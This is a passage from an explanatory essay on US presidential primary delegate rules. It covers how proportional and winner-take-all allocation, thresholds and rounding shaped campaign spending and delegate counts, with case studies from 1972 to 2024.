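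Each campaign counts equally in these estimates, whatever its budget, so they describe what a typical candidate did rather than where most of the money went. Facebook was also only part of a campaign's advertising, and television may have followed a different schedule.

According to the models, holding more contests on one day should bring spending closer to what it would be if all states voted at once. In 1988 southern and border states tried to achieve this by voting together on a Super Tuesday with more than a third of all delegates. Al Gore and Jesse Jackson spent considerable time in those states, but most candidates continued to campaign mainly in Iowa and New Hampshire. Individual Super Tuesday states received less news coverage than before, because Texas and Florida crowded out the smaller ones.

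Allman looked for a longer trend in candidates' schedules before the voting began, from 1988 to 2008. He expected a larger and earlier Super Tuesday to make Iowa and New Hampshire more important, since candidates would have less time to recover from a bad start. He found no reliable relationship with a straight-line model, but a curved one was statistically significant, which may mean that a crowded calendar draws candidates both toward and away from those two states. Six election years provide too few different calendars to be confident about the curve's shape.

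### Obama and the small states, 2008

Barack Obama's campaign for the 2008 Democratic nomination is the best-known case of planning around proportional rules. It organised in small states and caucuses that Hillary Clinton mostly ignored. Clinton had raised more than $100 million in 2007, yet her campaign made little or no effort in eight of the Super Tuesday states, according to Allman.

On Super Tuesday in 2008, Obama won Idaho's caucuses by about 80% to 17% and took 15 of its 18 delegates. Clinton won New Jersey's primary the same day by about 54% to 44%, which gave her 59 delegates to Obama's 48. Obama gained 12 delegates on Clinton in Idaho and lost only 11 in New Jersey, even though New Jersey had nearly six times as many delegates. About 21,000 people took part in Idaho, compared with more than a million in New Jersey.

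Under the spending formula, money wins more delegates in a state that a rival has neglected. If a rival spends $100,000 in a state with 18 delegates, a candidate who spends $400,000 there can expect 80% of the vote, or about 14 delegates. If both candidates are already spending $5 million in a state with 107 delegates, another $400,000 from one of them brings only about two more. In the model, when one candidate spends almost nothing in a state, the other has a reason to spend more there, so proportional spending is an equilibrium, unlike neglecting a state.

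The case also shows a weakness in that model, which treats Idaho the same way whether or not it divides its delegates. Obama's large margin there helped him only because the rule was proportional. Had both states been winner-take-all, Clinton would have led by 107 delegates to 18, and Obama would have gained nothing by winning Idaho with 80% instead of 51%. Models represent this better when they treat spending as changing votes and then apply the state's rule to convert those votes into delegates.

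Obama's spending plan may not have decided the nomination. Caucuses reward candidates with enthusiastic supporters, and he might have won many of them with a smaller organisation. Clinton neglected some states partly because she was short of money. After finishing third in Iowa, she had to lend her campaign millions of dollars. Early results may therefore have caused some of the spending gap that later helped Obama.

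### Giuliani and Florida, 2008

Rudy Giuliani, the former mayor of New York, planned to win the 2008 Republican nomination without winning Iowa or New Hampshire. He relied on Florida, which voted on January 29 and gave all its delegates to the statewide winner, to give him momentum in the large states voting a week later. These included New York and New Jersey, which were also winner-take-all.

The plan was sound in theory. Florida still had 57 delegates after the party halved its delegation, and the first-place finisher would win them all. In Strumpf's model, a candidate with strong states still to come can withstand early losses, and winner-take-all rules in those later states increase that advantage.

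Giuliani finished third in Florida with about 15% of the vote, received no delegates and withdrew the next day. A proportional rule with no threshold would have given him eight or nine delegates. Those would hardly have saved his campaign, so the winner-take-all rule did not cause his defeat.

Giuliani's campaign claimed to be bypassing Iowa and New Hampshire, but Allman points out that it spent a significant amount of time there, so the result does not prove that candidates cannot skip early states. Candidates are also more likely to announce such a strategy when they are already doing badly. If Giuliani turned to Florida because he was losing support in New Hampshire, that weakness explains both the strategy and the result.

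McCain faced the same rules. His campaign nearly ran out of money months before Iowa voted, and it had few resources anywhere but New Hampshire. He won there and then in Florida. Allman notes that on Super Tuesday he won more states and more delegates than any other Republican, and that his victories included California, Illinois, New Jersey and New York.

McCain had too little money for spending in the later states to explain those victories. His success suggests that an early win can help a candidate more than preparation in winner-take-all states with many times as many delegates. But McCain was already a nationally known senator who had won New Hampshire in 2000, and an unknown candidate might have gained less from winning there. Once he was ahead, winner-take-all rules gave him delegates faster than proportional rules would have.

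### Bloomberg and Super Tuesday, 2020

Michael Bloomberg, a billionaire and former mayor of New York, entered the Democratic race in November 2019. He skipped the four February states and concentrated on Super Tuesday, when 14 states with about a third of the pledged delegates voted. He far outspent all his rivals combined in those states. A podcast by the Niskanen Center, a think tank, said he and Tom Steyer, another billionaire, set records for television advertising in a primary.

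If all states had voted that day and each candidate's share of the vote had matched their share of spending, as the simplest formula assumes, Bloomberg would have won easily. Under that formula, a candidate who outspends all rivals combined by two to one gets 67% of the vote. Bloomberg received less than 20% in each of the 14 states, won only American Samoa, and withdrew the next day. For a two-to-one advantage to produce 15% of the vote, each of his dollars would have to be as effective as about nine cents of his rivals' spending. His actual advantage was larger, so each dollar would have been even less effective.

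The models can account for this by letting the effectiveness of money vary by candidate, as several do. But they don't explain why one candidate's dollar is worth so much more than another's, which is then the important question. Joe Biden spent very little in the Super Tuesday states and won ten of them. Three days earlier, he had won South Carolina by a large margin, and two of his rivals, Pete Buttigieg and Amy Klobuchar, had then left the race and endorsed him before Super Tuesday.

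Those events make it difficult to blame Bloomberg's calendar for his defeat. Voters who wanted a moderate candidate suddenly had one obvious choice, and Bloomberg had performed poorly in a televised debate two weeks earlier. Most models also assume that a candidate must take money from a state like Iowa to advertise in one like Texas, but Bloomberg could spend hundreds of millions of dollars of his own money and did not face that constraint.

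The Democratic rule did little to help him either. His vote share was close to the 15% threshold in many states and below it in most, so much of his vote earned no statewide delegates. Under winner-take-all he would have won even fewer delegates, but he might also have concentrated on one or two large states instead of advertising in all of them.

Steyer's campaign is a reason to doubt that spending earlier would have saved Bloomberg's campaign. Steyer put much of his money into Nevada and South Carolina, the last two states to vote before Super Tuesday. He finished third in South Carolina and left the race that night with no pledged delegates.

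## How closely delegates have followed votes

Steyer's third place in South Carolina earned him no delegates because he fell short of the 15% threshold. Gaps between votes and delegates occur under every delegate rule. Ansolabehere and King (1990), in *Measuring the Consequences of Delegate Selection Rules in Presidential Nominations*, measured them with a single formula:

delegate share = V^ρ ÷ (the sum of V^ρ for all candidates)

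Here V is a candidate's share of the vote in a state, and the exponent ρ (rho) shows how strongly the system favours whoever is ahead. If ρ is 1, each candidate's share of the delegates equals their share of the vote. As ρ rises above 1, leading candidates get more than their share and trailing ones get less, until at very high values the leader gets all the delegates.

The table applies the formula to the earlier four-candidate example, using Ansolabehere and King's estimates of ρ for the two parties in 1976.

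| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the vote | 40% | 35% | 15% | 10% |
| Share of delegates, ρ = 1.34 (Democrats) | 44.2% | 37.0% | 11.9% | 6.9% |
| Share of delegates, ρ = 3.64 (Republicans) | 60.6% | 37.3% | 1.7% | 0.4% |

In an even two-candidate race, a candidate who gains one percentage point of the vote gains ρ percentage points of the delegates, so Ansolabehere and King call ρ the system's responsiveness. They estimated it from state results in every contested nomination from 1976 to 1988.

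| Year | Republican responsiveness | Delegates for a Republican with 55% of the vote | Democratic responsiveness | Delegates for a Democrat with 55% of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 3.64 | 67% | 1.34 | 57% |
| 1980 | 1.88 | 59% | 1.28 | 56% |
| 1984 | Uncontested | – | 1.35 | 57% |
| 1988 | 1.95 | 60% | 1.61 | 58% |

The Republican system was more responsive in every year when both parties had a contest. The size of the gap in 1976 is uncertain because the standard error of the Republican estimate is 0.79. Values from about 2.1 to 5.2 are plausible, which would give a candidate with 55% of the vote between 60% and 74% of the delegates.

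High responsiveness should end a race sooner if one candidate is clearly ahead. At the Republican rate for 1976, a candidate who won 55% of the vote everywhere would have a majority of all delegates once states with 74% of the delegates had voted. At the Democratic rate, states with 88% of the delegates would have to vote first. But Gerald Ford and Ronald Reagan were so evenly matched in 1976 that the most responsive system in the study produced one of the longest races.

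### Responsiveness and the delegate rule

Ansolabehere and King also compared primaries that used proportional rules with those that did not, most of which used district-level winner-take-all. The difference was large for Republicans.

| Year | Proportional primaries | Other primaries |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 1.24 | 6.36 |
| 1980 | 1.40 | 2.53 |
| 1988 | 1.45 | 3.10 |

By these figures, an extra percentage point of the vote in an even race in 1976 brought a candidate about five times as large a share of a state's delegates in primaries without proportional rules as in proportional ones. In 1980 and 1988, it brought about twice as large a share. The earlier calculation, for a statewide winner-take-all contest between two candidates level in the polls, gave a ratio of eight. The actual incentive to spend in states without proportional rules was therefore probably weaker than in that example,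 at least after 1976.

Statewide winner-take-all contests, such as California's Republican primary, appear to explain only a small part of the high Republican figures. When Ansolabehere and King left out the winner-take-all states, their estimates fell only slightly. They concluded that the parties differed mainly because of who their voters were and where they lived.

Where a candidate's supporters live can affect the delegate count when delegates depend on who leads in each district. Suppose a candidate wins 55% of the vote in a state with ten equal districts. If the candidate has 55% in every district, they win all the delegates. If they have 75% in five districts and lose the other five with 35%, they win only half. A party whose factions live in different places will divide its delegates more evenly than one whose factions are mixed, even if both use the same rule.

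In three of the four years, Democratic caucuses came closer to exact proportionality than either kind of Democratic primary, and Ansolabehere and King could not distinguish the caucuses' responsiveness from 1. This was surprising because earlier writers, including Aldrich, had thought that caucuses, with their several rounds of local meetings, worked much like winner-take-all.

### Why proportional rules miss exact proportionality

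Even in proportional primaries, every estimate of responsiveness was above 1, although the Republican figures for 1976 and 1988 are too imprecise to rule out 1. Ansolabehere and King thought the threshold probably caused this, because it shifts delegates from minor candidates to leading ones.

Rounding can strengthen or weaken this effect. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Narrowing the Field through the Primary Process* gives the example of the 2008 Democratic primary in New Hampshire's second district, which had seven delegates. Of 146,871 voters, 7% chose candidates who fell below the 15% threshold, which left three candidates eligible for delegates.

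| | Barack Obama | Hillary Clinton | John Edwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 55,848 | 55,418 | 25,224 |
| Share of all votes | 38.0% | 37.7% | 17.2% |
| Share of votes for the three | 40.9% | 40.6% | 18.5% |
| That share × 7 delegates | 2.86 | 2.84 | 1.29 |
| Whole delegates | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Leftover delegates, by largest fraction | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Share of delegates | 42.9% | 42.9% | 14.3% |

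The threshold helped Edwards by removing weaker candidates, but he lost more from rounding and ended up with a smaller share of the delegates than of the vote. He also came close to winning no delegates. If about 3,200 of his voters had chosen one of the minor candidates instead, he would have fallen below the 15% threshold. A lead of 430 votes would then have given Obama four delegates to Clinton's three.

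The threshold can even hurt a candidate who clears it. In another of Macmillan's examples, three candidates compete for five delegates with 66.25%, 27.75% and 6% of the vote. Without a threshold, multiplying each share by five gives 3.31, 1.39 and 0.30. The runner-up has the largest fraction and gets the leftover delegate, for a result of 3-2-0. If the party first removes the third candidate for missing the threshold and recalculates the shares, the figures become 3.52 and 1.48. The leader now has the larger fraction and gets the leftover delegate instead of the runner-up, for a result of 4-1.

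Jones, McCune and Wilson (2023), in *Delegate Apportionment in the US Presidential Primaries*, call this the elimination paradox. They treat the process as a series of apportionment problems, which involve dividing a fixed number of indivisible things in proportion to something else. The national party first divides delegates among the states, then each state's delegates are split among its districts, and finally the candidates receive theirs. Rounding occurs at each stage, and the final result can be far from proportional.

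The Democrats' method for the last stage works well within a single pool of delegates. Jones and colleagues point out that Alexander Hamilton proposed it in the 1790s for dividing House seats, and that it can produce the whole numbers closest to the exact shares. In each pool, a candidate who clears the threshold always ends up less than one delegate away from their exact share of the qualifying vote. But the party repeats the calculation in every district, so errors of half a delegate in each of 20 districts can add up to ten delegates if they all go the same way.

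How the errors add up depends on the number of delegates in each district. In *Playing by the Rules*, Devine and Corrado (2008) calculated the vote share a candidate needs to gain an extra delegate in districts with four, five or six delegates. The table extends their arithmetic to districts of other sizes, assuming only two candidates receive votes.

| Delegates in district | Split when the leader has 51% | Leader's vote share needed for one more delegate |
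|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2-1 | 83.3% |
| 4 | 2-2 | 62.5% |
| 5 | 3-2 | 70.0% |
| 6 | 3-3 | 58.3% |
| 7 | 4-3 | 64.3% |
| 8 | 4-4 | 56.3% |

In a hypothetical state with one district of each size and the same result in every district, a candidate who rises from 49% to 51% of the vote goes from 15 to 18 of the 33 district delegates. Rising further to 56% brings no more district delegates.

About half of the districts that voted on Super Tuesday in 2008 had an even number of delegates, by Devine and Corrado's count. District results determined 1,094 of the 1,678 delegates at stake that day, and Clinton and Obama finished only a handful of delegates apart. A month later, Clinton won Ohio by ten points but gained only nine delegates on Obama, according to the Center for Politics. An exactly proportional split of the state's 141 delegates would have given her a lead of about 14. Proportional rules can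 thus shrink a candidate's lead over a strong rival, as well as enlarge a lead at the expense of weak candidates.

Exact proportionality may not be the right goal for a party. Jones and colleagues note that a legislature's seats are supposed to represent people, whereas a primary season has to end with one nominee. A method that favours strong candidates narrows the field and helps the party agree, while one that favours weak candidates keeps a wider range of opinion in the race.

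### Bias for or against a candidate

A system can be highly responsive and still treat candidates equally. Statewide winner-take-all is fair in this limited sense, because whoever finishes first gets all the delegates. Ansolabehere and King therefore added a separate term to their formula for each candidate's bias. The term is zero if a candidate gets the same number of delegates as a rival would with the same votes, positive if the candidate gets more, and negative if the candidate gets fewer.

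Ansolabehere and King used it to assess two famous complaints about the 1976 Republican race. Reagan claimed that he would have won the nomination if every state had used proportional rules. His opponents thought the existing rules had helped him. In July 1976 the Ripon Society (1976), a group of moderate Republicans, argued that the race was close only because of the disproportionate allocation of delegates, California's winner-take-all primary and the packing of caucuses. Ansolabehere and King found no significant bias for or against Reagan in either kind of primary, and concluded that he had "lost a fair fight". They had no vote totals for Republican caucuses, so they could not test the Ripon Society's complaint about caucuses.

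Their result doesn't fully answer Reagan's claim, though. It shows only that the rules treated the two men alike. California's rule counts as unbiased because it gave Reagan all the state's delegates and would have given them all to Ford if Ford had won, however many delegates it added to Reagan's total. Finding out whether Reagan would have won under proportional rules requires recounting the delegates state by state.

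Jesse Jackson complained in 1988 that primaries without proportional rules were biased against Black candidates and those far from the political centre. Ansolabehere and King found evidence to support his complaint. The bias against Jackson in those primaries was the strongest they found against any candidate in the seven races, though they couldn't tell whether race, ideology or the location of his supporters was responsible. Jackson had by then persuaded the party to abolish such primaries from 1992.

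In five of the seven races, at least one type of contest was biased in favour of the eventual nominee. The only bias against a nominee was in the 1988 Democratic caucuses, which favoured Al Gore over Michael Dukakis. With so few races, it is hard to know whether the rules helped these candidates win or winning candidates are better at turning votes into delegates, for example by recruiting people to stand as delegates in every district.

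### Winning every delegate in a state

The largest gaps between votes and delegates occur when one candidate wins all the delegates in a contest. Nikki Haley won the 2024 Republican primary in the District of Columbia with 63% of about 2,000 votes and received all 19 delegates. Donald Trump had 33% and received none. The party used a hybrid rule that gave every delegate to a candidate who reached 50%. If Haley had fallen short, the party would have divided the delegates among candidates with at least 15%. With the actual vote, that method would have given Haley 12 delegates and Trump seven.

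A candidate can also win all of a state's delegates without a majority of the vote. GeorgiaPol's *If All Delegates Were Allocated Proportionally, Trump Would Have Fewer* (2016) compared Trump's votes and delegates in each state that had voted by April 20 that year. He received all 50 delegates in South Carolina with 33% of the vote, all 99 in Florida with 46%, and all 58 in Arizona with 47%. He would have received about 90 delegates from the three states, instead of 207, if they had been allocated in exact proportion to votes. But in Ohio, where John Kasich finished first, Trump won 36% of the vote and none of the 66 delegates.

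Hybrid rules had similar effects once Trump began to win majorities. In New York he received about 95% of the delegates with 60% of the vote, while Ted Cruz received none with 14.5%, according to Siena College. A week later, five more states voted, four of them under winner-take-all or similar rules. Trump won 57% of the votes that night and 95% of the delegates, according to calculations in AllSides' *Undemocratic Delegate Count Goes Trump*.

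Over the whole season, the gap was smaller but still substantial. According to *2016 GOP Primary Overview* (Brown, 2016), Trump won 45% of the votes and 1,542 delegates, about 62% of the total. Cruz won 26% of the votes and 559 delegates, about 23%. Fitting the formula to these two candidates' national totals gives a responsiveness of roughly 1.8, close to the Republican estimates for 1980 and 1988. The comparison is loose because Ansolabehere and King used results from individual states and Trump had no active opponents in the last few contests.

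### Recounting the 1972 Democratic primaries

Researchers and commentators have often recalculated delegate totals from past races under different rules to see whether someone else would have won. These calculations share a weakness in that they keep every vote the same, even though candidates would have campaigned differently. Some candidates would also have left the race earlier or later, which would have changed voters' choices in the remaining states.

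In *Primary Rules, Political Power, and Social Change*, Lengle and Shafer (1976) took 15 of the 1972 Democratic primaries and applied three rules to each: statewide winner-take-all, proportional division with a 15% threshold, and district-level winner-take-all, which they called "districted". They argued that the rules often mattered more to a candidate's success than a state's voters did.

The table shows the actual result and two possible alternatives. The winner-take-all row adds up the delegates from the states where each candidate finished first. The proportional row uses the lower threshold of 5%, which Lengle and Shafer also tested.

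| Rule | Hubert Humphrey | George Wallace | George McGovern | Edmund Muskie | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statewide winner-take-all | 446 | 379 | 249 | 18 | 0 |
| Proportional, 5% threshold | 292 | 324 | 289 | 113 | 74 |
| Actual mixture of rules | 284 | 291 | 401.5 | 56.5 | 59 |

A different candidate leads in each row. With a 15% threshold instead of 5%, Humphrey, Wallace and McGovern would have had somewhat more delegates, and Muskie and the long-shot candidates would have had fewer.

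McGovern, who became the nominee, won more delegates than he would have under any of the three rules, while Humphrey and Wallace won fewer. This was mainly because states used different rules, and McGovern happened to be strong where the local rule helped him. Ballot design also mattered. Many states asked people to vote once for a presidential candidate and again for individual delegates, and lower-income voters, who tended to support Humphrey, were more likely to leave the second part blank. Lengle and Shafer estimated that Humphrey lost 20 delegates in Pennsylvania as a result and McGovern gained 15. Wallace led in Pennsylvania districts that had 16 delegates between them, but only two people were standing as his delegates there, so he lost the other 14.

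The winner-take-all row also depends heavily on which states are counted. The 15 primaries exclude California, which voted later and gave McGovern all 271 of its delegates. Adding California would move him from third place to first, with 520 delegates to Humphrey's 446.

Lengle and Shafer also measured how large a delegate lead each state could give its winner.

| State | Winner-take-all | Districted | Proportional, 15% threshold |
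|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 182 | 54 | 26 |
| Ohio | 153 | 39 | 3 |
| Michigan | 132 | 92 | 34 |
| Massachusetts | 102 | 102 | 44 |
| Tennessee | 49 | 49 | 31 |

Ohio had three times as many delegates as Tennessee, but its race was close, so under proportional rules its winner's delegate lead would have been only a tenth as large as the Tennessee winner's. Lengle and Shafer regarded this lead as a measure of a state's power within the party. It is a less useful guide to where a candidate should spend, because under a proportional rule one more point of the vote would have gained a candidate about 1.5 delegates in Ohio and half a delegate in Tennessee, however close either race was.

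### Recounting 2008

Hillary Clinton told reporters in May 2008, "If we had the Republican rules, I would already be the nominee." Whether she was right depends on how "the Republican rules" are defined.

Before Pennsylvania voted, the Center for Politics published a count that gave every state's pledged delegates to its winner, leaving out Florida and Michigan. Clinton led that count 1,427 to 1,260, although she had won only 14 contests to Obama's 30. Adding the remaining contests in the same way extends her lead to 1,806 to 1,447. A commentary for the Hoover Institution similarly claimed that Republican rules would have given Clinton a lead of more than 400 delegates.

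Republican state parties actually used a more varied mix of rules than this. In *Even Closer, Even Longer*, Arbour (2011) applied the 2008 Republican rules to the Democratic results and found that Clinton would have finished the primaries and caucuses just four delegates ahead. Delegates chosen at state conventions and the Republican version of automatic delegates would then have decided the nomination. Arbour's result is the better answer to Clinton's claim because it accounts for this mix of rules. It also suggests that Republican rules would have made this race longer, despite their reputation for ending races early.

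Neither result shows that Clinton would have won, because under winner-take-all rules Obama's campaign would have had good reason to move money from small caucus states to large ones. California alone was worth 370 delegates in the winner-take-all count, so if Obama had won it, Clinton's final lead of 359 would have become a deficit of 381. Her lead of four delegates in the other result is even less secure.

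Obama's actual lead in pledged delegates came partly from other rules too. He finished the season ahead by 106 of 3,406 pledged delegates, or 3.1%, but by only 0.4% of the vote, according to an essay published by the Hoover Institution. If both candidates had needed the same number of votes per delegate, his lead would have been 14 delegates.

Perfect proportionality within each state would not have removed this gap, because states differed in the number of votes per delegate. The party's formula averaged a state's share of the Democratic vote in the previous three presidential elections with its share of the Electoral College. This favored small states, which have more electoral votes than their populations warrant, and Republican states, which have more than their Democratic voters warrant. A state with 2% of electoral votes and 1.5% of Democratic votes would get 1.75% of the delegates,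 a sixth more than its Democratic votes alone would give it. Obama did well in both kinds of state. According to the essay's calculation, allocating delegates to states by Democratic votes alone would have cut his lead from 106 to 80.

Caucuses also helped Obama, because far fewer people take part in them than in primaries and the formula doesn't account for turnout. Idaho's caucuses had one delegate for about every 1,200 participants, while New Jersey's primary had one for more than 9,000 voters. This difference in turnout makes any national vote total a questionable standard for judging how closely delegates followed votes. Obama won Washington's caucuses by about two to one but led by only five points in a later primary there that awarded no delegates. If caucus states had held binding primaries, his margins there would probably have been smaller, but the national total would have included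 many more of his supporters.

Under proportional rules, John McCain would have won about 290 fewer delegates from eight states in the 2008 Republican race. He won Florida by 36% to 31% and took all 57 delegates, but a proportional split would have given him about 21. According to the Hoover Institution commentary, his 309 delegates from six winner-take-all states on Super Tuesday would have fallen to about 142, and his 158 from California to 71.

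McCain would still have been ahead in many of these states, but a smaller lead might have kept Mitt Romney in the race. Romney was wealthy enough to pay for a longer campaign himself, and the commentary suggests he might have done so at least until Ohio and Texas voted in March. A recount with fixed votes cannot account for this, because later Republican voters knew Romney had already withdrawn.

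### Recounting 2016

Trump had won 844 delegates by April 20, 2016, and GeorgiaPol calculated that he would have had 640 if each state had divided its delegates by vote share. The 640 figure is too high because GeorgiaPol's table credited Trump with 69% of the vote in Utah, which was Cruz's share. Using Trump's actual 14% lowers it to about 618. By this count, the rules had given him about 226 extra delegates, raising his share of delegates from 36% to 49%.

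Exact proportionality might have kept Trump from a majority. His 45% of the national vote would have been worth about 1,110 delegates, fewer than the 1,237 he needed. The proportional rules states actually use would have given him more, because their vote thresholds would have taken many delegates from his weaker opponents. Even without a majority, he would have entered the convention far ahead of Cruz.

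Mayer (2018), in *Was the Process to Blame*, judged that different delegate rules might have slowed Trump but probably would not have changed the result, because he dominated the primaries so thoroughly. King (2018), in *In the 2016 presidential primaries, party nomination rules benefited Donald Trump*, found that winner-take-all primaries helped him. The two conclusions are compatible, because a rule can add to a candidate's lead without creating it. But both depend on how rivals would have reacted. Proportional rules might have encouraged Marco Rubio and others to stay in the race longer, which could have divided the opposition to Trump further.

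In *'Rigged'?*, Wingfield (2016) recalculated that year's Democratic race between Clinton and Bernie Sanders using each state's Republican rules, which he also applied to the automatic delegates. Clinton would have secured the nomination on May 17, with 36 delegates to spare, instead of on June 7, the final major day of voting. Sanders stayed in contention longer because proportional rules kept giving him delegates in states he lost, such as Florida and New York.

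Recounting the 2016 Republican race under Democratic rules is harder than the reverse. As Wingfield points out, someone would have to decide how many automatic delegates to add in each state and whom they would support. Democratic rules also require results for each congressional district, which some Republican state parties never published because their own rules didn't use them.
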